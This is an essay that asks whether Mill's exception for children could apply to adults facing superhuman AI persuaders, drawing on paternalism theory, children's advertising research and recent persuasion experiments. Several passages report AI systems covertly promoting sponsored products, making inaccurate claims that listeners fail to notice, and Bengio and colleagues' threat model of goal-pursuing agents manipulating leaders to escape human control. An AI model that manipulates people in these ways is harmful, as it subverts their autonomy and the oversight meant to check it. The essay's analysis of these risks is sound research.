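# Mill's maturity-of-faculties exception and superhuman AI persuaders

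## Mill's exception for children and the question about AI persuaders

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may force a person to do something, or to stop doing it, only to prevent harm to others, and never solely for that person's own good. Philosophers still start from this rule when they argue about seat belts, drugs or gambling. Mill applied it only to adults, however, and allowed others to protect children from themselves.

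Some AI researchers worry that future systems could change people's minds far more effectively than any human can. An ordinary adult might then be as outmatched by such a system as a child is by a clever adult, roughly speaking. Would Mill's exception for children then apply to the adult? And would that entitle anyone to keep certain arguments away from adults, or to place them under some new kind of guardian? The answers depend largely on what Mill meant by maturity, and his text supports more than one interpretation.

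### The liberty principle and the maturity exception

Under Mill's rule, which commentators call the liberty principle, a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for using power over him against his will. The rule restrains the law, as well as public opinion where opinion works as a kind of coercion. It still allows others to reason with a friend who is about to make a mistake, persuade him or plead with him. Allowing persuasion but not force works well as long as a person can listen to persuasion and still decline it.

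Mill immediately limits the doctrine to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excludes children and anyone under the legal age of adulthood. He reasons that people who still need others to take care of them must be protected against their own actions as well as against injury from outside. On the same ground he excludes whole societies that he calls backward, which matters for his views on British rule in India. More generally, he holds that the doctrine does not apply until people can improve through "free and equal discussion". Once conviction or persuasion can guide them to their own improvement, nobody may compel them for their own good.

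This is a test of what a person can do, whatever their age, and a person passes it by being open to persuasion. Read crudely, it would count the people whom an AI system sways most easily as the most mature. The words "improved", "free" and "equal" have to rule out that reading, and Mill does not define "equal". He might have meant that both sides have the same standing to speak and answer back, or that their abilities are roughly level. His second chapter counts against the second meaning. He estimates there that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge it and the hundredth is capable only by comparison, yet he leaves all hundred at liberty. He relies on human errors being "corrigible", meaning that people correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, because wrong opinions gradually give way to facts and arguments.

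A large gap in ability does not by itself make someone a child in Mill's sense. A problem would arise if a persuader could change people's opinions whether or not the facts supported its claims, because discussion would then no longer correct errors.

A discovery about human minds could move the line on Mill's stated foundation, because he gave up any appeal to abstract right and rested his case on utility, which depends on facts. But the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill's essay, and only the first depends on facts in this way. It holds that people know their own lives best and care about them most, so compelling them for their own good usually does more harm than good. Dworkin thinks this yields a fairly weak presumption against compulsion, which evidence can overturn. The second argument is that the ability to choose is a good in itself,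 however unwise the choice, and that coercing adults for their own good denies their standing as independent persons.

Evidence that people choose badly does not weaken that second argument, but evidence that their choices are no longer their own might. Dworkin quotes a complaint by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that Mill credited the average person with the psychology of a middle-aged man, whose desires are fairly settled and "not liable to be artificially stimulated by external influences". A very good persuader would be such an influence, so Hart's complaint applies more strongly to AI than to anything he had in mind.

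### Three tests that can disagree

Mill's simplest test of maturity is legal age, which a birth certificate can settle without anyone examining the person's mind. A second test is the capacity to learn from discussion, and the bridge example in Chapter V of *On Liberty* contains a third.

Mill argues that if a man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back. Mill thinks this takes away no real liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the official may only warn him, since nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger. Mill makes an exception for anyone who is a child, delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting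 faculty". Such a state can be temporary, so an adult of sound mind can briefly lose the protection from being stopped by force.

A person can pass one of the tests of age, capacity for discussion and passing state of mind while failing another. A level-headed sixteen-year-old who changes her mind when she sees good evidence fails only on age. A man of fifty who has never let an argument change what he does passes on age but arguably fails on capacity. Someone in a panic may pass on both and still fail on state of mind until the panic ends. The consequences also differ. Being under age or lacking the capacity altogether is a lasting condition, during which other people run much of the person's life. A passing state of mind justifies little more than holding someone back from an unsafe bridge.

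Mill's tests diverge further when the persuader is an AI. The age test gives the same result whoever a person is talking to. An adult might be able to learn from discussion with everyone except the AI, and Mill has no category for such a person. The state-of-mind test looks more promising. A long, absorbing exchange could suspend someone's reflection while it lasted, and an outsider could interrupt it without treating that person as a child in any other respect. But this test covers only persuasion that works through excitement or absorption. If a system wins over a calm listener across several weeks with well-chosen facts, the listener has been reflecting the whole time, and Mill's bridge example doesn't justify stepping in.

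Mill expected someone to extend the exception to adults, and in chapter IV he has an imagined opponent ask why society protects children from themselves but not adults who are "equally incapable of self-government". Mill replies that society had complete power over these people throughout their childhood and could have used it to make them capable. If society lets many of them grow up "mere children", unable to act on a rational view of distant consequences, it is to blame and may not then ask for the further power to give them orders. This reply does not claim that all adults are capable of self-government.

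This reply is somewhat weaker against AI persuaders. It assumes that schooling could have prepared people, but no school could have prepared today's adults for a persuader that did not yet exist. The blame would shift to whoever built or released the system, which is a reason to act on them before acting on the listener. Another part of Mill's position applies better. In chapter V of *On Liberty* he objects to limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation, because this treats the labouring classes as children. He says nobody who values freedom would agree to govern them this way until every effort to educate them for freedom had failed and there was definitive proof that nothing else would work. Applied to AI, that standard would require a serious attempt to teach people to cope with such systems before anyone declared them unable to.

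*John Stuart Mill, Children's Liberty, and the Unraveling of Autonomy* (2017) argues, more radically, that Mill's border between dependent children and autonomous adults is untenable, because childhood discipline and socialisation leave adults unable to reach the autonomy he prescribes. If that is right, adults were never outside the exception, and a superhuman persuader would only leave them further short of that autonomy.

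### Paternalism and competence

Paternalism is the general name for protecting people from themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry gives three conditions: someone interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only in the belief that the person will be better off. Lying can qualify even though it involves no force, and so can withholding information the person has a right to. Keeping arguments away from adults so that they form truer beliefs would also count, and philosophers call this epistemic paternalism.

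A soft paternalist interferes with a choice only when it is uninformed, involuntary or not competently made. A hard paternalist will sometimes override even an informed, voluntary and competent choice. In the encyclopedia's version of the bridge example, the walker speaks only Japanese and the bystander cannot make him understand the danger. The soft paternalist holds him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about it. If he does and still wants to go on, even to his death, the soft paternalist lets go, while the hard paternalist may keep hold. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes Joel Feinberg's formula for the soft position, that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when it needs to step in temporarily to find out whether it is. The encyclopedia article *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) likewise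 defines soft paternalism by whether the person's choice was substantially voluntary.

That makes the meaning of "voluntary" very important, and the bridge example does little to clarify it. The walker lacks only one fact, that the bridge is unsafe. Someone whom an AI has talked into a bad investment may know every fact about it and want it very much. Whether her choice is voluntary then depends on how she came to want it.

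*Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* argues that Feinberg made the best available case against hard paternalism and that this case fails. On that view, nobody would have to show that adults are immature before shielding them from a persuader. It might be enough to show that shielding them did more good than harm. The maturity exception matters chiefly to people who, like Mill, oppose interfering with adults' own bad choices and so need a special reason to make an exception for AI.

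Competence means having the abilities that a decision calls for. Dworkin says that children lack some of the emotional and cognitive capacities needed for fully rational decisions. For example, they find it very hard to put off a pleasure for long. This lack shifts the burden of proof. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mill's position, the burden falls on whoever objects to interfering with a child, but on whoever proposes interfering with an adult of sound mind. Classifying adults as immature would therefore reverse the burden of proof for all of them, not just permit a few protective measures.

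Dworkin adds a moral limit on what parents may do. A parent who restricts a child is wagering that the child will later see that the restriction was wise. This limit would be hard to apply to a guardian with superhuman powers of persuasion, who could produce that later belief as easily as any other. The child's belief would then not be evidence that the restriction was wise.

### The comparison with a child

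*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. In rational persuasion, the persuader's goals are transparent and the evidence has to withstand the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and the listener's autonomy. In this report, a superhuman persuader is a system that changes beliefs or actions more effectively than the best human persuaders, across most people, subjects and settings. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that partly meets this standard. Because the definition concerns only effectiveness, a system could meet it with true premises and good arguments, and the people who talked to it might end up knowing more.

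In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) discuss the loss of human control over AI agents that pursue their own goals. They list persuasion among the abilities that would make such an agent dangerous. Because superhuman persuasion may be hard to imagine, they compare it to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's own interests. They attribute the advantage to greater knowledge, greater reasoning ability, stronger skills of psychological manipulation and a willingness to ignore ethical boundaries. They add that people have some defences against manipulation by other people, but that an AI system might find strategies those defences are not suited to, much as game-playing systems found moves in Go that the best human players had not foreseen.

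The analogy works well as an illustration, but it needs more support as an argument that adults are like children, and Bengio and colleagues do not claim to supply it. Surgeons also have superior knowledge and reasoning compared with their patients, but that does not make the patients children. Manipulation and disregard for ethics are facts about how the persuader behaves. Swindlers show both, and the usual response is to stop them without treating their victims as children. Evidence that adults facing such a system lose the ability to tell good reasons from bad ones, or to walk away, would support the analogy. The Go comparison suggests such a loss but does not show it, because a player who loses to an unforeseen move still understands the rules and can study the game afterwards.

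### Acting on the listener or on the speaker

Even if the evidence did come in, it would settle only whether adults are immature relative to such a persuader. It would leave open what anyone may do about it, who may do it, and whether they may act on the listener or the speaker. For example, if a stranger is talking a child into something harmful, a parent can protect the child by keeping them indoors, or can do so without restricting the child by sending the stranger away.

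Dworkin marks this difference with the terms "pure" and "impure" paternalism. A law that makes passengers wear seat belts is pure, because it restricts the same people it protects. A ban on making cigarettes is impure, because it restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers. He does not treat the cigarette ban as simple prevention of harm to others, because smokers can avoid the harm by not smoking, whereas people downwind of a factory cannot avoid its smoke. He suggests that impure paternalism may even need stronger reasons than pure paternalism, because it takes some liberty from people for someone else's benefit.

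How closely a persuader's audience resembles the smokers depends on the method of persuasion. Mill protects conduct that affects other people only when their consent is "free, voluntary, and undeceived". He lists falsehood in dealing with others and "unfair or ungenerous use of advantages over them" among the wrongs that deserve blame and, in grave cases, punishment. The liberty principle therefore does not protect a system that lies to its listeners or the people who run it. Stopping them counts as preventing harm to others and does not require judging anyone's maturity. The phrase about unfair advantages might also cover a system that says nothing false and persuades purely through superior ability, but Mill does not say when the use of an advantage becomes unfair.

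He comes closer to this case in chapter V of *On Liberty*, where he says that people should generally be free to advise others to do anything those others are permitted to do. He is less sure when the adviser makes a living from the advice, as the keeper of a gambling-house does. In favour of toleration, he says that earning money from an act cannot make it a crime, and that one person should be as free to persuade as another is to dissuade. On the other side, he says that the state may treat the value of gambling as an open question and so try to exclude advisers who cannot be impartial. He adds that nothing of value is lost if people choose, wisely or foolishly, "on their own prompting", free from the arts of those who profit by stirring up their inclinations.

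Mill finds considerable force in the case for restricting gambling-house keepers, but declines to decide whether it justifies punishing the keeper while the gambler goes free. He is firmer about people who sell alcohol. He calls their interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" that justifies restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise infringe liberty. The drinkers are ordinary adults, and Mill justifies regulation by the seller's interest in getting them drunk. A company whose AI system earns money by talking people into things is in much the same position, and the argument for regulating it would hold even if every customer were fully mature.

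Keeping arguments from listeners is harder to justify on Mill's terms, even if adults did fall under the exception. Turner points out in *The Arguments of On Liberty* that Mill's main defence of free discussion rests on fallibility, not on the liberty principle. Anyone who silences an opinion assumes that they cannot be wrong about it, and denies everyone else the chance to find out. That objection would still apply if the liberty principle didn't protect adults. But it also depends on factual premises about how discussion works. The legal scholar Vincent Blasi, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, asks whether those premises still hold now that digital technology has changed how people produce, distribute and receive arguments.

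Extending the exception to adults also raises the question of who would protect them. Children have parents, who are more capable than they are and usually love them. If all adults were children relative to AI, no human would be left to act as the parent. Officials and judges would be as easy to persuade as anyone else, and Bengio and colleagues point out that in a government or company with a strong hierarchy, a hostile system would only need to influence the leaders, who can in turn influence the people under them. The remaining candidate is another AI system. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, raises but does not answer the questions of when such a system might resist what a user says they want for the sake of their longer-term good, and whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define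 that good.

Adults, unlike small children, can also arrange their own protection in advance. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who knew that the Sirens' song enchanted men and ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. Dworkin thinks the crew had fairly good grounds for refusing to release him, because he had told them to refuse. Although Odysseus could not resist the song, it was still up to him how to deal with it.

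## Children and advertising: what an immature audience lacks

Very young children don't know what television commercials do to viewers, so they can't prepare for them as Odysseus did for the Sirens. Researchers have studied how children respond to advertising since the 1970s, making it the best-documented case of immature listeners meeting skilled persuaders who want something from them. Adults facing AI should count as children only if they lack roughly what these children lack.

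### Persuasion knowledge

The consumer researchers Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, complained that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders. They used the term "persuasion knowledge" for a person's beliefs about what persuaders are after, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. In their model buyers have goals too, so coping with a tactic need not mean refusing to buy. A shopper who notices that the salesperson praises every jacket she tries on may ignore the praise and still buy one that fits.

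This is close to what Mill needs from a mature listener, who has to hear out an interested speaker, allow for that interest, and judge the rest on its merits. But people mostly know about tactics they have already met. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. If an AI system found the kind of unfamiliar strategy that Bengio and colleagues warn about, adults would at first know as little about it as a five-year-old knows about celebrity endorsement.

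### What children know about advertisements, and when

Children first learn to tell an advertisement from the programme around it. Ali (2008), in *The development of children's understanding of advertisements on television and the Internet*, cites research in which children as young as four could do this with television. Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2009), in *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?*, put this ability a little later, describing children under five as seeing commercials mainly as entertainment. *Comparing children's and adults' cognitive advertising competences in the Netherlands* (2010) reports a survey of 294 children aged 8 to 12 and 198 adults aged 18 to 30. By the age of nine or ten, most of the children recognised advertising as well as the adults did.

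Children take longer to understand why an advertisement exists. Researchers distinguish selling intent, the aim of getting someone to buy the product, from persuasive intent, the aim of changing what that person believes or wants. Persuasive intent is harder for children to grasp because they have to realise that a stranger is trying to change their own minds.

Carter, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising*, showed a McDonald's commercial to 594 children aged 4 to 12 in Perth, Australia. They then asked the children what television advertising is for, using pictures as well as small discussion groups so that a limited vocabulary would not hide a child's understanding. Most children could describe the selling intent by the age of seven or eight. By eleven or twelve, 90% could, but only 40% showed any awareness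 of persuasive intent. The Dutch survey set a stricter standard by comparing children with adults, and its twelve-year-olds fell short on both selling and persuasive intent.

Children's knowledge of particular tactics is more uneven. According to *Children's understanding of advertisers' persuasive tactics* (2011), it grows between the ages of eight and twelve, with a jump at around ten. Children generally recognize celebrity endorsement as a persuasive tactic fairly early, and product demonstrations later.

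Rozendaal and colleagues studied 296 Dutch children aged 8 to 12 to test whether understanding advertising helps children resist it, as policymakers have often assumed. The researchers estimated how much advertising each child saw from the programmes the child watched, and asked how often the child wanted the kinds of things commercials promote, such as toys and ringtones. Children who saw more advertising wanted these things more. Neither recognising commercials nor understanding their selling intent weakened that link. Understanding persuasive intent weakened it among children aged ten and over, but was associated with a stronger link among younger ones. The researchers suggest that following a commercial leaves young children little attention for recalling what they know about advertising.

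The result is tentative because a survey of this kind cannot show causation. The measure of persuasive intent was also crude. It used three yes-or-no questions, on which the children averaged 1.88 correct answers, compared with the 1.5 expected from guessing.

A larger review, *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022), gives even less reason to rely on understanding as a defence. It covered 38 articles on children and teenagers, and pooled nine studies in which some participants saw advertising for an unhealthy product, such as sugary cereal or e-cigarettes, and others saw none or something neutral. Those who saw the advertising liked the brand or product more, by about 0.4 standard deviations. This puts the average participant who saw it above roughly 65% of those who did not, although the studies differed so much that the average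 is only a rough guide. Advertising affected teenagers as well as younger children. Of the seven studies that checked whether participants who understood advertising better were less swayed by it, five found no such protection and two found some.

These results make it hard to define a minor as someone who is susceptible to persuasion. Adults understand advertising and are still influenced by it, as Rozendaal and colleagues note most adults will readily admit, but nobody considers them minors for that reason. Young children often lack the knowledge that someone is trying to change their minds, and when they have it, they often can't use it at the moment they need it.

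A warning just before the advertisement might help with the second problem. *Strengthening Children’s Advertising Defenses* cites earlier research in which such warnings made people harder to persuade. But Packer and colleagues mention an experiment in which children who saw food marketing with a disclosure ate more of the advertised snack than a control group. They conclude that reducing children's exposure would probably work better than teaching or warning them.

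### When the advertisement is a conversation

Much of this research concerns television, where a commercial has a beginning and an end. A chatbot can recommend a product while it is helping with something else. *AI and platform companies are building an unaccountable persuasion pipeline* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, gives the example of an AI beauty adviser that the cosmetics brand Fenty Beauty launched on WhatsApp in April 2026. A teenager who describes her skin problems gets product recommendations mixed with videos and reviews, and sees nothing that is obviously an advertisement.

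Children have some ways of checking a chatbot. Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025, *Ask Me Anything*) built one for schoolchildren, who generally trusted its answers and called it "smart". Some first tested it with questions they could already answer. This is a sensible way to catch a source that makes random mistakes, but it would miss one that is accurate about everything except the product it promotes.

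Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 children and teenagers aged 8 to 18 build chatbots, using sliders to set traits such as confidence and transparency. Those aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident than those aged 14 to 18 did. Some of the younger ones deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what their makers intended. By that standard, a chatbot built to sell skin cream would be trustworthy if it sold skin cream. The older students connected trust with openness about what the chatbot did and didn't know. The comparison between age groups is exploratory, since it involves only 24 younger students and 15 older ones.

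In other research that Ozturk and colleagues review, older children are less inclined than younger ones to treat a machine as a person, but more inclined to believe the information it gives them, so trust does not simply fall with age. School-age children are also more sceptical than adults of robots that make mistakes, so they may have an advantage on this point.

Adults easily recognise a television commercial but often miss promotion in a conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 adults who regularly read e-books to choose a book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Among participants who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. Among those who talked to a chatbot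 instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, and fewer than one in four of them noticed any bias.

In another version, the researchers told participants in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books, and labeled those books "Sponsored." These adults had the information that young children lack, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

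But the participants also had little reason to resist. The book was free, and because sponsorship was random, a sponsored book was on average as good as any other. When the researchers later revealed which books they had promoted, most of those who had chosen their book over a dollar still kept it. Salvi and colleagues also compared the chatbot with a search page rather than with a good bookseller, who might have done as well. Their experiment shows that adults will follow a chatbot's advice on a small matter even when they know it is promoting something, but not that they would be unable to refuse advice against their interests.

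### Reasoning matures before self-control

Research on adolescents covers broader abilities than knowledge of advertising, and some of these mature years before others. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries, including China, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. They measured cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking, with tests of memory and verbal fluency, such as recalling a string of digits in reverse order. Psychosocial maturity meant the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations. They measured it with a questionnaire on resisting pressure from friends and with tasks that rewarded patience, caution and planning ahead.

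Cognitive capacity rose steeply until about 16 and then changed little, while psychosocial maturity was still rising after 18. Icenogle and colleagues call this difference a maturity gap and propose two legal ages to reflect it. One, perhaps 16, would apply to decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion. The other, 18 or older, would apply where those conditions might distort judgment.

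The cognitive result was fairly similar across countries, except in Jordan. Patterns of psychosocial maturity varied much more, and in Jordan and Kenya psychosocial maturity was not significantly related to age. Across the whole sample, age explained only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity. The researchers tested different people at each age instead of following the same people as they grew up, so some of the differences could be between generations.

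Cognitive capacity corresponds fairly well to Mill's test of whether a person can learn from discussion, and psychosocial maturity to his test of whether some passing state prevents reflection. But a persuader can partly control which one matters. A sixteen-year-old reading a leaflet at the kitchen table is in calm conditions. A system that chats with her at midnight, flatters her and tells her the offer ends in ten minutes creates conditions that are not calm, and it could do the same to a forty-year-old.

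The study does not support the idea that adults lack capacity when they are calm. Memory and fluency tests also do not measure how well someone weighs an argument from a speaker with an interest in the outcome, so a person might score at an adult level on all of them and still be a poor judge of a very good sales pitch.

### Why the law keeps a fixed age

If age predicts self-restraint so poorly, legislators need some other reason to rely on it. Most countries set adulthood at 18, and some, like the United States, set different ages for driving or buying alcohol. Icenogle and colleagues think developmental science should inform these age limits but not determine them. Advertising rules often stop protecting children at twelve, and Packer and colleagues found no threshold in the evidence that would justify that age.

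The alternative to a fixed age would be to test each person. Whoever wrote and marked the test would then decide who kept their liberty. Officials in the American South used literacy tests in this way to keep Black citizens from voting. A fixed age leaves officials nothing to interpret. It is also fair over a lifetime, since everyone spends the same number of years below it. It treats some mature sixteen-year-olds as immature, but only until they turn eighteen.

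### The objection to Mill's line

A fixed age makes sense as a rough stand-in for maturity only if adults have something that children lack. *John Stuart Mill, Children's Liberty, and the Unraveling of Autonomy* argues that upbringing keeps adults from having the autonomy Mill prescribed. The article instead recommends relational autonomy, an idea from feminist philosophy that people become and remain self-governing through their relationships. On this view, society should not deny children liberty outright, and it should stop treating complete independence as the ideal for adults.

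The best reply is that Mill doesn't require adults to be completely independent. In chapter III of *On Liberty*, he takes for granted that the young should learn what human experience has established, and he leaves mature people to interpret that experience for themselves. His test of maturity requires only that a person can learn from discussion. Suppose a woman with a strict Methodist upbringing reads an argument against her church at thirty, thinks about it for a year, and then leaves or stays. She passes the test either way, even though her upbringing supplied many of the standards she used. A four-year-old can't weigh an argument like this, and that difference is real even though people develop the ability gradually.

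This reply seems right. If adults count as mature because later reasons can still change beliefs that earlier influences gave them, then an AI persuader that left people with beliefs no later evidence could change would damage their maturity. To detect this, researchers would have to go back to the same people with good counterarguments and see whether they still responded, because the persuader's success rate would not reveal the damage.

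The article's proposal is useful even if its criticism of Mill fails. If people govern themselves partly through other people, an adult facing a strong persuader may need someone to talk it over with more than she needs a guardian. Similarly, Rozendaal and colleagues found that children whose parents talked to them about advertising wanted the advertised products slightly less.

### Which features of childhood carry over

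Five features of childhood help justify treating children differently. Most would be missing, or much weaker, in adults facing a far superior persuader.

- Children have a general shortfall. A seven-year-old needs help with money, traffic, medicine and strangers, whoever happens to be talking. An adult who is no match for an AI system can still deal competently with her bank, her doctor and her neighbours. Her shortfall would become general only if such systems had a hand in most of what she read and heard.
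- Everyone expects a child's shortfall to end, usually within a known number of years. Nothing comparable would close the gap between an adult and an AI system, and it would widen if the systems improved faster than people's defences. Restrictions that a child outgrows could last for the rest of an adult's life.
- Protection gives a child time to develop. This could hold in part for adults, who might get better at handling such systems with practice and teaching. A temporary restriction could buy time for that. But a restriction that kept them away from every strong persuader would also take away the practice, and the advertising research gives little reason to expect that teaching alone would be enough.
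- A child's guardians were once children. They remember something of what it was like, and the child can later tell them, as one adult to another, that they were too strict. No human has ever outgrown the position of an adult facing a superhuman persuader, so no human guardian could draw on such a memory. An AI guardian would never have been in that position at all.
- Anyone can check a child's age. Adults carry no public mark of how easily a particular system could sway them, and a test for it would give the examiner the power that a fixed age avoids. It is often easier to establish that a speaker is an AI system, so a rule that the public could check would probably have to apply to the system and not to the listener.

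## Trials of AI against expert human persuaders

Whether adults need any protection depends on how far AI systems outmatch them, and until recently researchers had little evidence of a mismatch. In a meta-analysis of seven studies, Hölbling and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans, according to Linch (2026) in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. Results varied considerably with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message, as Tadepalli notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Newer trials use stronger models in live conversation, and some test AI against professional persuaders.

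### Four experiments with expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues, most of whom work at Oxford University or the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners in total. They publicly registered their plans for each experiment before collecting data.

The first three experiments dealt with opinions. A listener rated her agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then paired her at random with an AI system or a human persuader, without telling her which. After a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, she rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the persuasive effect is how many points further the other listeners moved than this group. The AI systems included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok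 and Gemini, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

The researchers also gave the better human persuaders a lot of help. The debaters, for example, voted on which positions to argue, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a £1,000 top prize and a bonus for each conversation.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
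|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | Online workers representative of the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | Top performers among 1,154 entrants in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | Fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | Semifinalists or better in major international contests, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
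| Coached elite debaters (43) | Returning debaters, after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the best human persuaders seem to have been less persuasive than the average AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every persuader in the first two experiments, and the highest human estimate, for a coached debater, was 4 points below the AI average. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups who talked to humans.

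Board-game players have improved by studying the machines that beat them, so the researchers had the debaters study the AI. A coaching tool let them practise against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. They had trailed the AI by 6.0 points in the experiment before coaching, and they trailed it by 4.1 in the one after.

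Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked much better. An unrestricted system wrote nearly 300 words per message and sent them almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7).

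The researchers think the AI systems' lead came from the quantity of information they provided. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed-down ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. But this is only a correlation among group averages, and the slowdown changed more than the number of claims, so the evidence that speed and length matter is stronger than the evidence that the number of claims explains why. Either way, a regulator worried about this advantage could limit the system's output without restricting its listeners.

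### Donations, and opinions ten months later

The fourth experiment measured donations. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children, after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, listeners gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and about 21p more after talking to the AI. Linch objects that giving away part of a pound may reveal little about real donations. That seems fair, particularly since the pound was a bonus they had just received. Still, the result shows that AI's lead extends beyond the opinions people report to what they do.

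Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the listeners from the first three experiments rated their opinions again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

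This counts against the worry that an AI persuader would leave people with beliefs that nothing could later change. But an opinion can drift back because someone has forgotten the conversation, which is different from giving it up because of a good argument. Listeners also had few conversations, whereas regular chatbot users might have one every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition would sustain or strengthen the effect.

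### Whether listeners can tell true claims from false ones

Mill relied on discussion to correct errors, so his test of maturity depends less on how much listeners change their minds than on whether true claims persuade them more than false ones do. If so, they track the truth at least to some degree.

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the persuaders' factual claims against the web, and asked listeners whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with listeners' sense of having been lied to (r = 0.05), accounting for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in it. Listeners who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned a lot, as did those who heard more accurate ones. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones.

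The researchers didn't assign persuaders to be accurate or inaccurate, so these are associations, and mistakes by the automated checker would make any real relation look weaker. The claims were also hard for listeners to judge, because there were 37 in 14 minutes, or roughly one every 23 seconds, and many were presumably about statistics that hardly anyone knows by heart.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that a listener hears 100 true claims and 100 false ones. She accepts 80% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones, so she now holds 80 true beliefs and 40 false ones. If all anyone knows about a claim is that she accepted it, the chance that it is true has gone from 50% to 67%. More generally, if a share $p$ of the claims are true, and she accepts true claims at rate $t$ and false ones at rate $f$, then the share of her accepted claims that are true is

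$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

A less discerning listener accepts 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, which leaves her with 80 true beliefs and 80 false ones. The discussion has not helped her tell them apart, because a claim she accepts still has a 50% chance of being true.

The discerning listener makes plenty of mistakes, but discussion improves her beliefs, which is all Mill requires. The other listener's beliefs are only as accurate as the speaker's claims. If 90% of those claims are true, so are 90% of the ones she accepts, which is nearly as good as the discerning listener's 95%. If only 20% are true, she gets 20% and the discerning listener gets 33%. Neither does well with a dishonest speaker. So even if adults turned out to be bad at telling true claims from false ones, making the speaker honest might help them more than restricting what they hear.

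### Is the weakness specific to AI?

The main text of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper gives a single correlation for persuaders in general, so it doesn't show whether listeners judged human persuaders any better. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, and they cite Mill among their reasons for expecting truth to have an advantage. Their participants answered two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed some of them with an adviser assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

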